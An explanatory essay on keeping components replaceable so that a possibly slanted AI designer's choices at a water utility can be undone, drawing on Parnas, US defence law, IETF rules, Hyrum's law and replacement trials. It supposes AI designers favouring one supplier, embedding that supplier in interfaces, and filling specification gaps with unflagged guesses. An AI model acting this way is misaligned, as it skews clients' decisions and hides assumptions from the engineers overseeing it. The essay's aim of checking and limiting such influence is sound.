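Interchangeability limits influence because a designer's choices inside a component last only as long as the component does. Suppose 540 of the water utility's 600 free choices are inside components and 60 are in the interfaces between them. A designer that picks company A 60% of the time gives company A 60 more choices than an even-handed designer would, 54 inside components and six in interfaces. The engineers can undo the 54 by replacing components, provided the new designer doesn't share the slant. The other six remain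 because every replacement has to fit the same interfaces. Each of these six probably matters more than a choice inside a component, since other parts depend on it.

### Hiding decisions behind an interface

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing a small indexing program into modules. The program makes new versions of each line of text by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, so "check pump valves" also produces "pump valves check" and "valves check pump". It then lists all the versions, including the original lines, alphabetically.

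The first design had a module for each main step, such as reading the lines, making the versions, sorting them and printing them. Parnas thought most programmers would divide the job roughly this way. But the modules all worked directly on the text in the computer's memory, so changing how the program arranged it there meant changing every module.

In the second design, one module stored the text, and the others called it to get what they needed, such as the third character of the second word in line five. A programmer could then change how the text was stored by rewriting only that module. In this approach, which Parnas called information hiding, each module hides a design decision from the others behind an interface that reveals as little as possible.

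The utility could give other programs only two ways to use its archive of old sensor readings, one to save a reading and one to fetch a sensor's readings between two times. A new designer could then replace the archive's compressed files with plain text tables without affecting the alarms.

Parnas pointed out that both designs could produce the same running program. The utility's acceptance criteria test how the software runs, so a design could pass all of them and still be very hard to replace. The engineers have to test separately how easily a design can be replaced.

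### The US law on weapon systems

The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires major defence programmes that passed certain approval points after 1 January 2019 to use a "modular open system approach" as far as practicable. Congress extended the requirement to other defence programmes in 2021. The approach must allow contractors to add, remove or replace major components throughout the system's life.

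The programme must also verify the interfaces between components. An interface can follow a widely supported standard, or the contractor can deliver a machine-readable definition of how components pass values to each other, with an explanation of what each field means.

The main check comes before full development begins, when the U.S. Code's *Requirement to Address Modular Open System Approach in Program Capabilities Development* requires the approving official to state in writing that the interfaces are clearly defined and that the government has arranged to obtain the necessary intellectual property rights. The official can instead find that a modular open system approach isn't practicable.

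Until Congress changed part of the law in December 2025, the military departments had to use commercial and consensus standards in major interfaces as far as practicable. The U.S. Code's *Requirements Relating to Availability of Major System Interfaces* now directs them to ensure that interfaces come with the documentation a third party needs to add its own components. This is closer to what the utility needs, because following a standard doesn't guarantee that an outsider can build a replacement.

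There is more evidence about how many programmes use the approach than about whether it works. GAO reviewed 20 programmes, and 14 reported using it to at least some extent. None provided a documented analysis of its costs and benefits. The Army had a consultant's study that generally supported the claim that it saves money, but officials said nobody had validated the study.

The Navy and the Air Force made different design choices for two related missiles. The Navy decided against an open design because of short-term costs and delays, and didn't obtain the data rights it would have needed. The Air Force was adapting the same missile, and its leadership insisted on a modular design. Air Force officials expect this to make development cost more and later upgrades cost much less. Development and purchase may account for only about 30% of a weapon's lifetime cost, so a manager who looks only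 at those costs will tend to undervalue replaceable parts.

### The internet's rule on independent implementations

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has tested specifications by asking for at least two independent implementations (working products built to the specification). If two teams can build products that work together, the specification probably contains most of what a newcomer needs.

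*Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) set out the test for moving a specification from the first of three levels to the second. It required two implementations that came from different code bases and were "functionally equivalent or interchangeable". They had to demonstrate every feature, and the IETF would remove any they hadn't. If the technology was patented, each implementer had to get a licence separately. The working group's chair documented the tests, and the IETF's steering group decided whether the specification advanced.

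Few specifications advanced, so the IETF merged the top two levels in 2011. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) kept the requirement for two independent implementations, but both now had to be in widespread use. It dropped the formal test report on the grounds that widespread use was enough to show that products worked together. The specification also had to be free of known errors that would stop a new product from working with existing ones. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft of the next version of the process, keeps these conditions. The draft was in a final round of working-group comments in July 2026.

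Most internet standards have never passed this test. In *Running Code*, Huston (2021) counted 4,832 documents on the standards track. Only 122 (2.5%) had reached the top level, and about 79% were at the entry level, which usually requires no implementation. Huston concludes that many participants see no practical difference between the levels. Some working groups ask for reports of working implementations anyway, and companies have a strong commercial reason to make their products connect.

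The test would be less reliable with AI designers. If two related models misread an unclear passage in the same way, their programs will work together even though the specification is incomplete. This can happen even when the code bases are different, so the utility would want at least one implementation from an unrelated model or from human engineers.

### A purchasing rule that failed

In the 1980s, IBM, Digital and other computer makers each had their own way of connecting machines, so a customer who bought one company's mainframe had to buy its terminals and printers too, often at a premium. International standards bodies tried to end this with a common set of standards, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), and many governments adopted purchasing rules (GOSIP) to push suppliers to use it.

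Suppliers were supposed to offer products that followed the government's version of OSI. But according to Huston, agencies argued that their circumstances were different, and vendors helped them write the excuses. The available OSI products were incomplete, and it was doubtful that they worked with each other. Customers instead chose the internet's own protocols, which came with working software that cost almost nothing.

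Huston clearly prefers the internet's approach, but OSI did lose. A purchasing rule can't make products interchangeable if the standard behind it doesn't work, and the rule is weak if buyers can easily exempt themselves. The US defence law has a similar weakness, because it lets officials determine that an open design isn't practicable.

### Behaviour that nobody promised

An interface document specifies how a component should behave, but other programs can come to depend on anything the component actually does. Hyrum's law, named after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once an interface has enough users, every observable behaviour will have somebody depending on it.

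Suppose the interface document requires the utility's message service to deliver every message, but not in any particular order. Company A's service happens to keep messages in order, and the alarm program works well with it for two years. Then a replacement delivers "pump stopped" before "pump started", and the alarm program treats the stopped pump as running. The replacement meets every requirement in the document, but the system no longer works. If 30 programs use the service and each has an independent 5% chance of depending on behavior the document doesn't guarantee, the chance that at least one does is about 79% (1 − 0.95³⁰).

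Conformance tests, which check components against the interface document, can find many of these problems. The engineers should test both the message service and the programs that use it, sending those programs messages late, twice and in the wrong order. They can also deliberately vary behaviour that the interface document doesn't promise. The developers of the programming language Go, for example, randomised the order in which programs go through a map, a kind of lookup table, so that programmers couldn't rely on any particular order.

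### Data and skills that don't move

Replacing the archive program doesn't move the readings stored in it. If the old program can export readings 20 times as fast as the utility records them, two years of readings will take about 36 days to export, and ten years about six months. The engineers may know only the old program's tools, and the utility may not have the right to share that program's interface with a competitor.

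The contract can specify the rights, the export format and the minimum export speed before the archive grows. Each year, the engineers can check that the export works by loading a full copy into another program. Taking turns operating that program would also keep their skills up to date.

### An interface written by the designer it should limit

If the first AI designer writes the message interface, it may, even without intending to, include a field for a company A account number or require a feature that only A offers. Parnas admitted that even the second indexing design had an interface that revealed too much. The interface fixed the order in which one module supplied its lines, although the other modules didn't need this, and so ruled out designs that produced the lines in a different order.

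The utility's engineers could write the interface themselves, or have a second AI designer draft it and the first criticise it. They should also avoid building one supplier's product into the requirements. Salz and Bradner give a similar principle for the IETF. Its steering group generally shouldn't make a company's proprietary specification "required" or "recommended" when competing ones are technically equivalent.

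### A standard that gives everyone the same slant

Even neutral people writing an interface have to make some choices that the requirements leave open, and a national standard applies those choices to every utility at once. If the standard favours one way of working, utilities will have no alternative in use to compare their own practice with.

Huston describes how the standards body for ATM, a telecoms network technology, couldn't decide whether each packet should carry 32 or 64 bytes of data. It compromised on 48, or 53 with the five-byte header, so every manufacturer had to build for a size that neither side had wanted.

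A standard does less harm of this kind if it covers only what components need in order to connect and its owners review it regularly. Another remedy is to allow several interfaces and translate between them. The US defence law ordered the Pentagon to test a translation tool from its research agency, DARPA, and to assess whether such tools remove the need for strict common standards. However, a translator is another component, which someone has to design and check.

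### Replacement trials

Many of these problems stay hidden until someone tries to replace a component. The utility could find them earlier by scheduling replacement trials, a stricter version of handing over a small part of the system each year. A trial could have four steps:

1. Give an outside designer the interface documents and conformance tests, but not the existing code.
2. Record every question the designer asks and every assumption it makes, since each may point to a gap in the documents.
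3. Run the new component beside the old one on copies of the same live data, and investigate any differences.
4. Switch one pumping station to the new component for a week, then switch back.

The second step needs care with AI designers because a model may fill a gap with a guess instead of flagging it. The engineers should require a written list of assumptions.

The utility doesn't need to do this for every component. GAO says that managing hundreds or thousands of open interfaces can be costly and impractical, and recommends concentrating on components that are likely to change, often fail, or have to work with other systems. For the utility, the message service and the archive are obvious candidates. Defence officials also warned GAO that public interfaces may help attackers find weaknesses, so the utility should probably share its documents only with designers it has hired.

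### Whether AI makes replacement cheaper

AI has already made it much easier to rebuild a program's source code from the finished program. By October 2026 hobbyists were using it to do this for commercial video games, work that used to take teams of volunteers years.

Rebuilding a game suits AI agents because they can automatically check their work against the original. In the strictest check, the agent compiles its source code and compares the output with the original program byte by byte. It can keep trying until the two match.

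The utility could use this method if a supplier went bankrupt without handing over its source code. But if the original component relies on company A, an exact copy will too, as will any second maker's version of the same design. The engineers could still read the rebuilt source to find undocumented behaviour before ordering a different design. They would need to check the legal position first.

A different design can't match the original byte for byte, so it is harder to check. The engineers could record the old component's inputs and outputs and replay the inputs to the new one, but this would test only situations that occurred during the recording. If a power fault happens once every three years on average, two years of recordings have about a 51% chance (e^(−2/3)) of missing it.

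Faster coding also shortens only part of the work. Suppose replacing a component takes 40 days of programming, 30 of testing, 20 of moving data and 10 of training. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the total falls from 100 days to 64. If it also makes the testing ten times faster, the total falls to 37. Rebuilding games benefits from both speedups and needs little data migration or training, so it is close to the best case.

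The new designer may also come from the same lineage as the old one. It could then fill gaps in the interface document with the same assumptions and choose company A again. If it sees the old code, it may well stay with A because A is already there. The trial would then go smoothly, because the replacement would do everything the original did, including things the document never required. A smooth trial with a related model is therefore weak evidence that the component is replaceable.

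AI probably makes replacement cheaper overall, especially where the utility has good automatic tests. The engineers should choose a designer from another lineage, withhold the old code from it, and forbid company A's products in at least one trial, so that the trial also helps limit slant.

### A checklist for the message service

A buyer can use the questions below to test whether a component is replaceable. The results shown are invented and are for the utility's message service, built in change 12.

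| Question | Test | Result at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| Are the documents complete? | An outside designer builds a working version from them alone | Partly: it makes 14 assumptions that the documents should have settled |
| Does anything depend on unpromised behaviour? | Engineers send messages late, twice and out of order | Fail: the alarms depend on the order |
| Is the interface neutral? | Two rival suppliers check whether they can support every field | Fail: one field holds a company A account number |
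| Can the data move? | Engineers export all stored messages and load them into another program | Pass: it takes two days |
| Does the utility have the necessary rights? | A lawyer checks the licences for the interface and the data | Pass |
| Can the staff run a replacement? | The night shift operates one on a test system for a week | Fail: only one engineer can restart it |
| Is the new designer unrelated to the old one? | The vendors disclose their base and teacher models | Pass: no known link |
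| Does the replacement work in service? | One pumping station uses it for a week, then switches back | Not yet tried |

The utility shouldn't treat this service as replaceable yet. The alarms are the most urgent problem, because a missed alarm could let a tank overflow. The engineers could fix this problem by numbering the messages so that the alarm program can put them in order. Moving the account number into company A's own settings file would make the interface neutral, and training a few more people would cover the night shift.

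After filling the gaps in the documents, the engineers could try the replacement at one pumping station. They should also add the test with late, repeated and out-of-order messages to the acceptance criteria, so that a later change doesn't bring the same problem back.
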